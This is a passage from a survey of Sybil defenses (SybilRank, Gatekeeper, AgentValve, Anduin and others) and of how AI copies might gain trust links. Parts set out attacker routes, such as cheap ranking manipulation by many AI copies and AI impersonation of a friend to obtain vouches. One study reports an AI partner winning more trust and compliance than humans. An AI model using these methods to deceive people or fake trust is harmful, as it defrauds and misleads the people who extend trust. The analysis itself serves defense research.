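Advogato, an online community for free-software developers that Raph Levien started in 1999, used a joint flow to decide whom to accept. Members certified one another, and the site placed capacities on accounts instead of on links. An account's capacity depended on its distance from the seeds, and the closest accounts got the most. Each accepted account used up one unit of flow and could pass on the rest.

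For example, suppose a seed with a capacity of 13 certifies three people with a capacity of 4 each, and each of them certifies three others with a capacity of 1. The seed keeps one unit and passes on twelve, the next three people each keep one and pass on three, and all thirteen accounts get in. If one of the people with a capacity of 4 also certifies a thousand copies, at most three copies can get in, possibly in place of honest members. If someone with a capacity of 1 certifies the copies instead, none get in, because that person keeps the only unit they receive.

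Advogato's limit therefore depends on which honest members an attacker fools. The attacker gains a lot when its copies befriend people close to the seeds, and nothing from fooling the same member again. The system could only measure whether other members had certified someone. Some users expected it to shut out cranks and called it a failure when controversial members gained the right to post on the front page.

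Tran, Li and colleagues (2010) used a similar idea in Gatekeeper, which works without a central operator. An account called a ticket source sends out roughly as many tickets as there are honest accounts, divided equally among its neighbors. Each neighbor keeps one ticket and divides the rest among its own neighbors that are one step farther from the source, which do the same. In one example, a source gives ten tickets to each of two neighbors, and each of them keeps one and sends three over each of three links. An account with no neighbors farther out destroys the tickets it has left.

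Tickets from a single source reach only about 60% of honest accounts, and if the source is near an attack edge, many of its tickets can reach Sybil identities. Gatekeeper therefore uses many sources, which the account making the decision finds by random walks. It admits a suspect if tickets from at least a set fraction of the sources reach it, for example 20 out of 100. An honest account that one source misses is likely to receive tickets from others, while an attacker with few attack edges can't be close to many randomly chosen sources.

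Tran and colleagues proved that Gatekeeper admits O(log *g*) Sybil identities per attack edge. If *g* stays fixed as the network grows, this bound is constant, whereas SybilLimit's rises with log *n*. The proof assumes that the honest region is a random expander graph, in which links are random and every group of accounts has many links to the rest. Real friendships are much more clustered. Cao, Sirivianos and colleagues found in *Aiding the Detection of Fake Accounts in Large Scale Social Online Services* that Gatekeeper did worse than SybilLimit in simulations on samples of real networks.

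### SybilRank and the Tuenti trial

SybilRank, Cao and colleagues' method, is for a company that can see its entire friendship graph. It first assigns trust to known honest accounts, called seeds. In every round, each account divides all its trust equally among its friends, with no share sent directly back to the seeds. The process stops after about log *n* rounds, when trust has spread through the honest region but little has crossed into the Sybil region. SybilRank then divides each account's trust by its number of friends and ranks the accounts by the result.

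Both the early stop and the division matter. If the process ran forever, each account's trust would become proportional to its number of friends, and dividing by that number would give every account the same score. Cao and colleagues show this with five honest accounts and four fake ones, with a single attack edge joining the two groups. They place 648 units of trust on two honest accounts. After four rounds, the honest accounts have between 30 and 48 units per friend, and the fake accounts have between 5 and 18. After more than 50 rounds, all nine accounts have 27 units per friend.

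Extra links among the fakes don't help them in SybilRank. In simulations, Cao and colleagues raised the number of links from each fake to other fakes from 4 to 40. The fakes moved up the ranking under EigenTrust but down under SybilRank. This is because a fake with more fake friends sends less of its trust back toward the honest region, and the bottleneck becomes narrower. EigenTrust also favored accounts near the seeds so strongly that more than 9,400 of 10,000 honest accounts had scores indistinguishable from those of fakes.

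If attack edges are placed randomly and the honest region is fast-mixing, at most O(log *n*) fakes per attack edge outrank honest accounts. This is the same kind of limit as SybilLimit's, so it also weakens as AI copies make human friends. In a sample of 10,000 Facebook accounts with 5,000 added fakes and 1,500 attack edges, a random honest account still had a 70% chance of ranking above a random fake, compared with 50% for guessing.

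SybilRank's main field trial ranked the 11 million accounts in the August 2011 friendship graph of Tuenti, then Spain's largest social network. Tuenti employed 14 people to inspect accounts that users had reported, but only about 5% of the reported accounts were fake. The researchers checked the 2,000 lowest-ranked accounts, all of which were fake, and then sampled 100 at random from each block of 50,000 going up the list. Nearly all accounts in the lowest block were fake, as were about 90% of the lowest 200,000. The researchers estimated that inspecting those 200,000 would take about 570 hours and find 180,000 fakes, while finding as many through user reports would take about 10,300 hours.

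Above the lowest 200,000, the share of fakes fell abruptly to about 50% and then to about 10%. Cao and colleagues say this is because fakes with many real friends rank high. Before running the method, they also removed links from accounts with extremely many friends, because some well-maintained fakes had that many. Tuenti kept the total number of fakes on its network confidential, so the 90% figure measures how reliable the bottom of the list was, but not how many fakes the method missed.

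Tuenti also suited the method because people could join only by invitation and many of its fake accounts were linked to each other. By contrast, most of the fakes researchers had detected on the Chinese network Renren had no links to other fakes.

### AgentValve: a limit on money at risk

AI agents now choose and pay sellers without a person checking each one. More than 550,000 agent identities were registered in blockchain-based markets by October 2026. Two designs from late 2026 apply flow limits to these markets. Both build on Bazaar, by Post, Shah and Mislove, which calculated reputations from maximum flow over past successful sales.

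In *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026), each trust link carries an amount of money. Suppose Alice's agent wants to pay Dev's agent $5 and has no direct link to it, but trusts Blake's agent, which trusts Dev's. A program on a blockchain checks that both links have at least $5 of free capacity. It then sends $5 straight from Alice to Dev, without taking any money from Blake, and reserves $5 on each link.

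If Alice reports that she is satisfied, the program frees the $5 on both links and adds $5 to a direct link from Alice to Dev. If she is neutral or misses the deadline, it only frees the $5 on both links. If she complains, it permanently removes $5 from both links.

Each payment reserves part of a link's capacity, so all payments across that link share the same limit. Suppose two links lead from honest agents to a group of fakes, each with a capacity of $10. Honest buyers can then have at most $20 at risk with the whole group at any moment, even if it contains thousands of fake sellers with huge capacities on the links between them. A simple review score has no such limit. In the ERC-8004 agent registries, one fake review costing a few cents or less can lift a typical agent's rating past a trust threshold.

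Zhang and colleagues tested this by adding up to 10,000 Sybil identities behind a fixed set of links. The amount at risk stayed the same under AgentValve but rose 10,000-fold when they set payment limits by counting positive reviews. This confirms that the program follows the mathematics, but it provides little evidence about how many links fakes could obtain in a real market, because the researchers fixed that number.

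The limit also blocks honest payments. On a graph of 1,055 agents built from Ethereum transactions between January and August 2026, 44 of 100 sampled payments had no route with enough capacity. When each payment could use up to eight paths of up to ten links each, 50 of the 100 went through. On a denser artificial graph of 8,192 agents, all the sampled payments went through. AgentValve therefore blocks the largest share of honest payments in a young market, where few agents have dealt with each other.

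Malicious buyers can also destroy capacity between honest agents by paying through their links and then complaining falsely. AgentValve limits this damage by capping the length of routes. If a route can have at most *H* links, attackers can destroy at most *H* − 1 dollars of this capacity for each dollar they pay to honest sellers.

The guarantee covers the money at risk at one moment, not losses over time. A new seller can buy a first link from one of the system's seeds by paying a fee equal to the link's capacity, and every satisfied customer adds more capacity. An AI copy that does ten $10 jobs well for one buyer ends up with a $100 link from that buyer. If buyers notice a fraud only after the reporting deadline, the program has already freed the capacity, and the seller can cheat them again.

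### Anduin: what it costs to buy a high rank

*Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) ranks sellers using payments instead of reviews. The payments are made through x402, a standard that lets software pay for a web request in digital dollars. The data cover 66 million payments worth $6.1 million over 157 days to August 2026, and the median payment is one cent.

Anduin follows paths of three payments. If Alice's agent has paid a weather service, and another buyer has paid both the weather service and a map service, the map service becomes a candidate for Alice. The strength of the path depends on how much money was paid on each link. An attacker can create any number of buyers, have them pay the attacker's own shop, and get the money back, minus a small fee. But to connect these buyers to Alice, the attacker has to spend money at shops she already uses.

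Ramji and colleagues compare three ways of combining the paths. Suppose Alice has paid the weather service $4. One other buyer has paid each service $8, and another has paid each $1. Ordinary maximum flow gives the map service a score of 4, because the total can't exceed what Alice spent. A second version counts each buyer separately and gives 4 + 1 = 5. The third, amplified flow, multiplies Alice's $4 by the number of connecting buyers and lets them share the result, which gives 8.

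Ramji and colleagues proved that, in all three versions, an attacker who spends *m* dollars at honest shops can't raise its own shop's score above *m*, even with amplification and no matter how many identities it uses. The bound holds because the payments from the attacker's fake buyers to those honest shops form a cut that totals *m*.

To test the rankings, the researchers checked whether each method had put the right seller first for 813 buyers who later paid an established seller for the first time. They also calculated the least an attacker would have to spend to put its own shop at the top of all 813 lists, or in the top 25. Collaborative filtering, the standard method for recommendations based on similar customers, here counts how many of a candidate seller's customers have also paid a seller that the buyer has paid.

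| Method | Next seller ranked first | Cost of first place | Cost of a top-25 place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of buyers | 3.7% | $217,539 | $310 |
| Collaborative filtering | 23.2% | $358 | $50 |
| Maximum flow | 4.8% | $4,673 | $898 |
| Separate flows added up | 20.0% | $4,330 | $494 |
| Amplified flow | 22.8% | $8,259 | $554 |

Plain maximum flow ranks sellers poorly because many of them tie at the ceiling set by the buyer's own spending. Amplified flow is almost as accurate as collaborative filtering and costs 23 times as much to manipulate. The $8,259 is 20% of what the 813 buyers had spent in the previous 90 days. For attackers who need only a place in the top 25, manipulating amplified flow costs 11 times as much as manipulating collaborative filtering. An attacker can also concentrate on the biggest customers, and taking first place with the largest buyer, who had spent $12,612,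 costs $291.

These are small sums for a company, though they would rise as buyers spent more. The sample is also narrow, since only 3,656 of 136,646 buyers made a payment in the following month, and the 813 came from those 3,656. The test measured which seller a buyer chose next, not whether the service was good. A buyer with no payment history gets no ranking.

A principal with many working copies could pay much less than the table suggests. Ramji and colleagues count money spent at honest shops as lost, which is correct for fake buyers that want nothing from those shops. But if a thousand copies already buy weather data and maps for their work, that money isn't lost. The principal can use those purchases to rank its own shop highly by having the copies pay that shop too, at a cost of about 1.7 cents in fees per payment.

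### A cap on the total

Under a joint flow, copies share the trust that crosses their links to honest participants. If each of the *kN* links between *N* copies and their human friends has a capacity of *u*, the copies' combined influence is at most *ukN*. Adding copies with human friends raises the total, as it does under SybilLimit, but adding friendless copies only reduces each copy's average share.

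A system can set a firmer limit by giving each person a fixed amount of trust to hand out, as EigenTrust does. Suppose 1,000 people each have ten units and give two to AI copies. The copies then have 2,000 of the 10,000 units, whether there are a hundred copies or a million. The copies' share depends on how each person's trust is divided. If the software splits it equally among all their friends, as SybilRank does, someone with ten human friends and ninety copies as friends gives the copies 90% of their trust.

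Such a cap works best when a system can distribute something in proportion to trust, such as credit, storage or weight in a rating. If a million copies share 2,000 units of trust, each has 0.002 on average. Giving a full vote to every account with a score above zero would defeat the cap. Weighting votes by trust would preserve it, but an honest newcomer with one weak link would have only a small fraction of a vote.

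## How scarce links to fake accounts were before AI

SybilGuard, SybilLimit and SybilRank assume that honest people in real networks accept few links to fake accounts and that the honest region is fast mixing. Flow-based limits such as Advogato's need only the first assumption. Between 2010 and 2016, researchers examined how well both assumptions held.

### Strangers on Facebook

*The Socialbot Network* (Boshmaf, Muslukhov and colleagues, 2011) describes an experiment in which software ran 102 fake accounts on Facebook for eight weeks. The accounts posted random quotations from a website to look active, but they did not hold conversations.

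The bots first sent friend requests to 5,053 users chosen at random, and 976 of them (19.3%) accepted. Over the next six weeks, the bots sent requests to 3,517 friends of their new friends. People accepted 3,055 of the 8,570 requests in total, so subtracting the first 976 leaves 2,079 acceptances (59%) among the friends of friends. (The paper's text gives 1,921, or 54.6%, which does not match its total.) The rate rose with the number of mutual friends, reaching 80% among users who shared many with a bot.

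Only one in five people accepted a friend request from a complete stranger. Sending requests took the bots almost no effort, so even this low rate gave them a steady supply of links. At 25 requests a day, a bot could expect about five new friends a day from strangers alone.

The bots ended with an average of 30 friends each, and these friendships were not concentrated in a few accounts. SybilLimit stops excluding fake accounts once they have one human friend for every ten fake accounts, and these bots had 300 times as many. In a network of a million people, 3,055 attack edges (links between fake and real accounts) would let about 30,000 fake accounts past SybilLimit.

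Facebook had an automatic system that checked every action on the site. Its designers had written that fake accounts could not spread anything far because they lacked trusted connections. SybilGuard is based on much the same assumption. The system blocked 20 of the 102 accounts, all 20 after users had reported them as spam. Boshmaf and colleagues found no sign that it had detected an organized campaign.

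The researchers concluded that a network such as Facebook is useless for detecting Sybil identities. This is true if a defense treats every Facebook friendship as trust, which Yu warned against. But the experiment does not show that 3,055 people would have exchanged keys with a stranger in person or by phone. A defense could also count only friends who interact, as Yu suggested. Zhong and Sastry (2017), in *Systems Applications of Social Networks*, cite studies in which the network of people who interact was much sparser than the network of declared friendships. Bots that only posted quotations would probably have had few links in the sparser network.

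### The fake accounts on Renren

Researchers ran the Facebook bots, so the bots show only what an attacker could do. *Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild* (Yang, Wilson and colleagues, 2011) studied real attacks on Renren, then China's largest social network, with 120 million users. Renren gave Yang's team its records of about 560,000 Sybil accounts it had banned since 2008. A new detector the team built found another 100,000 between August 2010 and February 2011.

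Graph defenses look for a dense cluster of fakes with few links to ordinary users, called attack edges. On Renren, 80% of the Sybil accounts had no link to any other Sybil account, and nearly all their friends were ordinary users. The rest formed 7,094 separate groups, each with more attack edges than internal links. The largest group contained 63,541 Sybil accounts, with 134,941 internal links and 9,848,881 attack edges, or 73 attack edges per internal link and 155 per Sybil account.

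Even the links between Sybil accounts were mostly accidental. Yang and colleagues looked at the order in which 1,000 Sybil accounts from the largest group had made their friends, and found other Sybil accounts at random points in the sequence. Attackers who wanted their accounts to vouch for each other would have linked them first and approached real users afterward. The programs that attackers used to manage the accounts searched for popular users, who are more likely to accept strangers. Successful Sybil accounts become popular themselves, so the programs sometimes picked them by accident, and Sybil accounts accept almost every request.

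SybilLimit can tolerate up to about one attack edge for every ten honest users. The largest group of Sybil accounts on Renren, with less than a tenth of the Sybil accounts in the study, had made one attack edge for every twelve users of the network. These edges did not all exist at the same time, because Renren kept banning accounts, but the total is still far above what the designers of these defenses expected.

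The data cover only the accounts that Renren caught. The new detector looked for accounts whose friends did not know each other, so it would have tended to miss fakes in tight clusters. But Renren had found more than four-fifths of the accounts by older methods, such as spam filters and user reports, which did not depend on the shape of the graph. The attackers' purpose probably matters more than how the accounts were caught. Most of these accounts existed to spread advertising to their friends, and an attacker who wants votes would have less reason to collect so many friends. At Tuenti, where SybilRank did well, many of the fakes were linked to each other.

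In 2013, Alvisi and colleagues tested five defenses against the Renren pattern. They added isolated Sybil identities with many attack edges to a graph of 63,392 Facebook users in New Orleans. They then measured how often each defense ranked a random honest user above a random Sybil identity, which guessing would do 50% of the time.

| Method | Honest user ranked above Sybil identity |
|---|---|
| Gatekeeper | 49% |
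| SybilLimit | 45% |
| SybilGuard | 44% |
| Personalized PageRank, divided by number of friends | 37% |
| Mislove's community-detection algorithm | 34% |

All five methods did worse than guessing. This is probably because each Sybil identity had many links into the honest region, while many real users had only a few, so the fakes were better connected by these methods' standards.

### How many attack edges hide a Sybil region

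The Renren pattern has almost no Sybil region. Alvisi and colleagues also asked how many attack edges an attacker needs to hide a large, densely linked Sybil region. Yu and colleagues had shown that about one attack edge per Sybil identity is enough in fast-mixing graphs. Alvisi and colleagues extended this result to graphs with any conductance, including those with narrow bottlenecks of their own.

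Suppose the honest region has *m* links and conductance φ. The attacker builds a Sybil region whose conductance is at least φ and which has between φ*m* and *m* links. The attacker then adds *g* attack edges at random, choosing accounts in proportion to how many friends they have. According to the theorem, if

φ*m* log(1/φ) ≤ *g* ≤ *m*,

then with high probability the conductance of the combined graph is at least some fixed fraction of φ. A method that looks for an unusually narrow bottleneck will therefore find nothing suspicious.

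The New Orleans graph has 816,886 links and an estimated conductance of 0.020. With natural logarithms, the threshold is 0.020 × 816,886 × log 50, or about 64,000 attack edges, which is one per user. *Communities, Random Walks, and Social Sybil Defense* (Alvisi, Clement and colleagues, 2014) gives a later version of the theorem that counts link ends instead of links, which doubles the figure. The theorem does not specify a constant factor, so both figures are only order-of-magnitude estimates.

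Alvisi and colleagues used an exact copy of the Facebook graph as the Sybil region. The attacker tried to create one attack edge for every friendship in the original graph, and each attempt succeeded with a fixed probability.

| | No attack | 1% of attempts succeed | 10% of attempts succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack edges | 0 | 8,119 | 81,434 |
| Attack edges per honest user | 0 | 0.13 | 1.3 |
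| Share of honest users' link ends that lead to Sybil identities | 0 | 0.5% | 4.7% |
| Estimated conductance of the whole graph | 0.020 | 0.005 | 0.020 |

With 8,119 attack edges, the division between honest users and Sybil identities is by far the narrowest bottleneck in the graph. Only 0.5% of the honest users' link ends lead across it, which is the conductance of 0.005 in the table. With 81,434 attack edges, 4.7% lead across. But the honest region already contained a group of real users with only about 2% of its link ends leading out, so the Sybil region no longer stands out. When the researchers repeated each attack 20 times for the later version, the average conductance was 0.005 under the weak attack. Under the strong attack it was 0.031, which is higher than before the attack.

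By the same arithmetic, the division stops being the narrowest at about 33,000 attack edges, or one for every two users. The theorem's threshold is higher because the proof has to cover every way of dividing the graph, including divisions that cut through both regions.

The copied region has as many Sybil identities as there are honest users, so 81,434 attack edges give each Sybil identity an average of 1.3 human friends. Bots as successful as those on Facebook in 2011 could have created that many attack edges with about 2,700 accounts.

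Other properties of a graph are even easier to imitate. Alvisi and colleagues considered three besides conductance:

- The spread of friend counts looks normal without any attack edges, because the attacker can copy it.
- The longest distance between two accounts stays within a normal range once there is a single attack edge.
- The clustering coefficient, which measures how often a person's friends know each other, changes by no more than a constant factor however many attack edges there are.

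Their result therefore supports Yu's focus on conductance, but shows that about one attack edge per user is enough to defeat defenses that rely on it.

### What links among copies are good for

The Sybil accounts on Renren blended into the graph, but they behaved differently from ordinary users. In a sample of 1,000 Sybil and 1,000 normal accounts, people accepted 26% of the Sybil accounts' friend requests on average and 79% of those from normal users. The friends of Sybil accounts were also rarely friends with each other. Of the 1,225 possible pairs among an account's first 50 friends, about 47 were friends with each other for a normal user and fewer than one for a Sybil account.

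Yang and colleagues turned this into a simple test. It flags an account that sends more than 20 requests in a set period, has fewer than half of them accepted, and has a clustering coefficient below 0.01. The test caught 98.7% of the Sybil accounts in the sample and wrongly flagged 0.5% of the normal ones. They chose the thresholds after studying the same 2,000 accounts, so these results look better than they would on new accounts. An adaptive version also worked in live use. During two weeks in December 2010, Renren received about 1.5 complaints for every 100 accounts it banned, and nearly half came from Sybil accounts.

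Alvisi and colleagues recommended adding such checks to graph defenses in layers. An attacker can get past the acceptance-rate check by having its Sybil identities send requests to each other, since they always accept. But this creates links among the Sybils, and graph methods are good at finding regions with many internal links and few attack edges.

Suppose honest people accept a share *p* of requests from Sybil identities, and the site flags accounts whose acceptance rate is below *T*. To gain *a* attack edges, the Sybil identities have to send *a*/*p* requests to honest people. If they also make *i* links among themselves, they send *i* + *a*/*p* requests in total, and *i* + *a* of them succeed. To avoid being flagged, they need

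(*i* + *a*) / (*i* + *a*/*p*) ≥ *T*.

Multiplying out gives *i*(1 − *T*) ≥ *a*(*T* − *p*)/*p*, and so

*a*/*i* ≤ *p*(1 − *T*) / (*T* − *p*).

This is the largest number of attack edges the Sybil identities can have per internal link. With *p* = 10% and *T* = 50%, it is 0.05/0.4, or one attack edge for every eight internal links. Alvisi and colleagues' example has only seven, which isn't enough. With seven internal links and one attack edge, eight of the Sybil identities' 17 requests succeed, or 47%, which is below *T*. With eight internal links, nine of 18 succeed, which is exactly 50%. Alvisi and colleagues seem to have arrived at seven by treating 1/8 as the attack edges' share of all links, when it is the ratio of attack edges to internal links.

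The limit weakens quickly as people become more willing to accept requests. The table shows the limit for the acceptance rates from Facebook and Renren, with *T* at 50%.

| Share of requests that honest people accept (*p*) | Attack edges allowed per internal link |
|---|---|
| 10% (Alvisi and colleagues' example) | 0.13 |
| 19% (Facebook, strangers) | 0.31 |
| 26% (Renren) | 0.54 |
| 36% (Facebook, all requests) | 1.29 |
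| 50% or more, including 59% (Facebook, mutual friends) | No limit |

As *p* approaches *T*, the denominator approaches zero and the limit disappears. The Sybil identities then pass the check through their real friendships, without links among themselves. Raising *T* would help, but normal users on Renren averaged only 79%, so a much higher threshold would flag many of them.

Even if honest people accept only 10% of Sybil requests, the check does not isolate the Sybil region enough for a graph method to notice it. With eight internal links for each attack edge, one in 17 of the region's link ends (5.9%) leads out, while the New Orleans graph already had a natural bottleneck of 2%. To get the Sybil region below 2%, honest people would have to accept fewer than 4% of its requests. Alvisi and colleagues acknowledged that their bound was loose and hoped that better checks would tighten it.

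Links among copies don't help an attacker get past SybilLimit, but they do help against a check on acceptance rates because they make unpopular accounts look popular. They may also make fake accounts more convincing to people. In a pilot for the Facebook experiment, the site blocked 14 of 15 fake accounts. For the main experiment, Boshmaf and colleagues had the bots befriend each other and post updates, and Facebook blocked only 20 of 102. Because they made both changes at once, the links may not fully explain the drop.

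Later defenses built such checks into the graph method. Koll, Schwarzmaier and colleagues, in *Thank You For Being A Friend* (2017), found that three of these defenses made many errors in simulations where people accepted 20% of friend requests from strangers and up to 70% when they shared friends with the sender.

### Real networks mix slowly

The assumption of fast mixing held up only slightly better. In *SybilLimit*, Yu and colleagues used walks of 10 to 15 steps and took the system's good results as a sign that the networks were fast mixing. In *Measuring the Mixing Time of Social Graphs* (2010), Mohaisen, Yun and Kim measured mixing time directly in 15 social network datasets.

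They compared the chance that a walk is at each account after a given number of steps with the long-run chance, which doesn't depend on the starting point. The total variation distance between the two is the largest difference in the probability they give any set of accounts. A distance of 0.1 means that knowing where the walk began changes the probability of finding it in any set of accounts by at most ten percentage points. The mixing time is the fewest steps that bring this distance below a chosen value ε from the worst starting point.

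For a large network, they calculated a lower bound from μ, a number between 0 and 1 that comes from the table of probabilities for a single step. The closer μ is to 1, the longer the walk remembers its start:

mixing time ≥ μ / (2(1 − μ)) × log(1/(2ε)).

For a network of 614,981 computer scientists linked by joint papers, μ was 0.997494. With ε = 0.1, the bound is 199 × 1.61, or about 320 steps. Networks of physicists and of Enron employees needed 200 to 400 steps, and the blogging site LiveJournal needed about 1,500 to 2,500. SybilLimit's proofs use a much smaller ε, about 1/*n*, which requires even more steps.

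Mohaisen and colleagues found that walks from typical accounts mixed considerably faster than walks from the worst starting point, so the worst case may be a poor guide to how well a system works for most users. In a sample of a million Facebook users, walks from the best-placed tenth came within 0.00001 of the long-run odds after 100 steps, while the bound for the worst case was still about 0.01. But in most of the networks, even walks from typical accounts needed more than 10 to 15 steps to mix.

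SybilLimit can work with imperfect mixing. Mohaisen and colleagues showed this by running it without an attacker and lengthening the walks until a verifier accepted almost everyone. Some networks needed much longer walks than Yu and colleagues had used. Longer walks weaken the defense because they make SybilLimit accept more Sybil identities per attack edge. With walks of 100 steps instead of ten, it would accept about 100 per attack edge, so one human friend for every 100 copies would be enough to get all the copies accepted. The guarantee would also fail at a tenth as many attack edges.

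Yu and colleagues had avoided much of this problem by repeatedly removing accounts with fewer than five links before their experiments. When Mohaisen and colleagues did the same to the network of computer scientists, the worst-case distance after 100 steps fell from about 0.2 to 0.03, but the network shrank from 614,981 people to 145,497. Alvisi and colleagues found that this trimming removes 36% of the users in the New Orleans graph and over 85% in a network of Wikipedia editors. A system that did this would turn away most newcomers, who have had little time to make friends.

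The two assumptions also tend to conflict. Networks of people who really know each other, such as co-authors, offer the kind of trust Yu and colleagues wanted, but they mixed slowly. The large Facebook samples mixed faster, but Facebook users accepted bots as friends. LiveJournal is an exception, since it mixed slowest of all and did not require people to have met. In *Improving Social Network-based Sybil Defenses by Rewiring and Augmenting Social Graphs*, Mohaisen and Hollenbeck observed that fast-mixing networks tend to have one large core and looked for ways to rewire slow ones, though a link that software adds to speed up mixing does not record anyone's trust.

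### Communities that look like Sybil regions

Slow mixing usually means that a network consists of close communities with few links between them. *An Analysis of Social Network-Based Sybil Defenses* (Viswanath, Post and colleagues, 2010) compared SybilGuard, SybilLimit and two other systems, and found that all four in effect rank accounts by how well connected they are to the verifier. In such a network, they find the community around the verifier and treat everyone outside it as suspect.

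If Alice's community of chemists in Lisbon has only a few links to a community of nurses in Oslo, the nurses look to her much like a Sybil region behind a few attack edges. A cut-off strict enough to exclude the Sybil identities may exclude the nurses too. If an attacker's copies befriend the chemists, the copies can rank above the nurses.

Viswanath and colleagues also tested Mislove's ordinary community-finding algorithm, which did about as well as the special-purpose defenses. But an algorithm built for cooperative data can fail badly against an attacker. Mislove's starts from one account and repeatedly adds the neighbor that gives the group the lowest conductance. Alvisi and colleagues showed that if each Sybil identity in a chain is linked to the two before it and the two after it, the next identity in the chain can always be the best addition. An attacker with just two attack edges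 can then get the entire chain accepted, however long it is.

### A list for each community

Alvisi and colleagues proposed giving each honest user a whitelist, a ranked list of trustworthy accounts from the user's own community, instead of trying to classify everyone. They rank accounts using personalized PageRank with the user as the seed, and divide each account's score by its number of friends, as SybilRank does.

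They proved that the list is reliable for most users in a community if few enough links lead out of the community. If the community's own mixing time is τ steps, the number of outgoing links must be much smaller than the number of its members' link ends divided by τ. For example, if 500 people have 20 links each, making 10,000 link ends, and τ is five, the number of outgoing links must be far below 2,000. This number includes links to both honest outsiders and Sybil identities. If each member befriended four copies of an AI system, the links to those copies alone would exceed the limit.

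In simulations on the New Orleans graph, the whitelist method did about as well when 5% of attempted attack edges succeeded as SybilLimit did at 1%, and it didn't require removing poorly connected users. In another test, Alvisi and colleagues turned random users into Sybil identities until 50,000 links joined them to honest people, then added more Sybil identities to reach a total of 10,000. The method ranked the accounts almost perfectly. Users in this graph average 26 friends, so about 2,000 Sybil accounts must have held all the attack edges, and the other 8,000 had no honest friends.

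The same method scored only 37% against the Renren pattern, where every Sybil identity has its own honest friends. It is good at excluding fakes that are linked to real users only through well-connected fakes, but much worse at excluding fakes that people have befriended individually.

A whitelist is also of limited use for elections or payments, because each user has a different one. SybilRank combines rankings from many seeds into a single list, but Alvisi and colleagues cautioned that a seed near an attack edge may give high scores to Sybil identities. They knew of no proof that limits the damage to the combined list. They suggested whitelists for tasks such as crowdsourcing, in which a user needs enough reliable helpers but not all of them.

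### If some people will accept anyone

Schoenebeck, Snook and Fang-Yi Yu dropped the assumption that attack edges are scarce in *Sybil Detection Using Latent Network Structure* (2016). In their model, a random fraction of honest people are gullible, and Sybil identities can link to them without limit but not to other honest people. They call the Renren pattern a periphery attack, because its isolated fakes resemble the many real users at the edge of a network who have only a few scattered links. They consider it impossible to tell the two apart from the graph alone, so their method approves only people in the well-connected core, but they proved that it approves no Sybil identities under the model's assumptions.

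The method assumes that people have positions in a social space, whose dimensions might be where they live, how much they earn, how long they studied and what their politics are. People close together in this space are likely to be friends. A real member of the core therefore has many friends who are close to one another, while a Sybil identity that links to gullible people all over the network has no clear position, however many friends it collects.

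Suppose 100 people live close together in this space, and a real member knows about half of them. If 20% of people are gullible, a Sybil identity can befriend only about 20 of the 100. Because gullible people are scattered at random, the chance that 35 or more of the 100 are gullible is below one in a thousand, and the chance of reaching the same proportion is even lower in larger neighborhoods. Making friends in other neighborhoods doesn't help the Sybil identity, since it doesn't bring it any closer to this one.

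The weak point is the assumption that gullible people are scattered at random and that the others always refuse. Boshmaf and colleagues' results suggest that whether people refuse depends on what their friends have done. About 19% of strangers accepted a bot's friend request, but up to 80% did when they had many friends in common with it. An attacker could therefore start with the 20 gullible people in a neighborhood of 100 and use those friendships to win over the others. If 80 of the 100 eventually accepted, the Sybil identity would have more friends there than a typical real member.

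## How many human friends AI systems can make

The bots that averaged 30 Facebook friends each in 2011 did so without holding a conversation. With language models, one principal can now hold thousands of conversations at once. Whether this makes attack edges easy to create depends on what a trust graph counts as a link.

People can chat with an account, come to see it as a friend, or formally vouch for it. A single chat adds no attack edge. A friendship adds one if the system treats friend lists or regular messages as a sign of trust, and a vouch adds one in any system that relies on vouching. Most of the research concerns chats, and some concerns friendship. In the experiment closest to vouching, people installed an app because someone they had met online a week earlier asked them to.

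### Passing as a person

In a Turing test, people try to tell a machine from a person by talking to both. *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026) describes a large one by Jones and Bergen, in which 284 people each took part in eight five-minute rounds. In each round, an interrogator exchanged messages with a person and an AI system side by side, then chose which was the person. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) reports that interrogators took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time when the researchers had given it a character to play. In another test, 1.5 million players had two-minute chats with either a person or a bot. Those talking to a bot recognized it 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

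Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected a language model to do worse in Finnish than in English, because models learn from much less Finnish text and everyday Finnish differs markedly from the written language. They had 36 judges question ChatGPT 5.2 and another person for as long as they liked. Seventeen judges correctly identified the person, 16 mistook the model for the person, and three were undecided. With so few games, the judges' true success rate could be as high as two in three. But they took 30 to 100 minutes and knew that one of the two was a machine, a warning that members of a vouching network usually don't get.

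The judges also relied most on writing style. Half of them looked at it first, and those who judged by it, most often by slang, were wrong more often than right. Questions about memories and feelings worked somewhat better, as did questions that targeted known weaknesses of language models. But judges who asked about personal experience were less confident in their verdicts.

AI systems are easier to recognize by voice than by text. *Human or Machine?* (2026) reports that people correctly judged 84% of spoken conversations between a human and a machine. They also misjudged 30% of conversations between two humans, so a network that admitted people based on a phone call would turn away many real people. SybilGuard's designers wanted friends to exchange keys in person or by phone, and a call still filters out more AI systems than a text chat does.

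Copies could also try to pass as people whom members already know. Wellyanto and colleagues built a system that imitated one of the paper's authors, using ten years of the author's messages, and tested it on 20 friends and colleagues. In seven of ten rounds, the system was more convincing than a friend who was also imitating the author. The real author beat it in 13 of 20 rounds, but neither result differs reliably from chance.

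An impersonator that good could write to Blake's friends as Blake and ask them to vouch for his "new account". It would gain attack edges from existing friendships instead of having to make new ones. But the game gave players set topics, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper, to steer them away from questions like "What did I give you for your birthday last year?" A suspicious friend would start with that kind of question. Wellyanto and colleagues also describe an earlier study in which imitations fooled strangers far more often than acquaintances. The attacker also needs access to each victim's messages, which makes this harder to do on a large scale than befriending strangers.

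### A week of trust

In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) tested whether an AI system can win trust over days. They were studying romance-baiting, a fraud in which criminals befriend people by text for weeks or months and then persuade them to put money into a fake investment. Twenty-two volunteers agreed to text with two strangers for a week, for at least 15 minutes a day with each. The volunteers thought the research was about how people form relationships online. The researchers told them only at the end that one stranger was a person and the other an AI system.

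On the seventh day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI system persuaded ten volunteers (46%), and the human partners persuaded four (18%). The volunteers also gave the AI system higher scores for emotional trust and sent it 70% to 80% of their messages. Several described it as a good listener, and one called the conversations almost addictive.

Six people account for the whole difference in compliance, and the two partners recommended different apps, which may explain part of the gap. The volunteers came mostly from a university community, and ten of the 32 who started the main study dropped out. The human partners were university recruits with six hours of training. Gressel and colleagues expect real scammers, who have months of practice, to do better.

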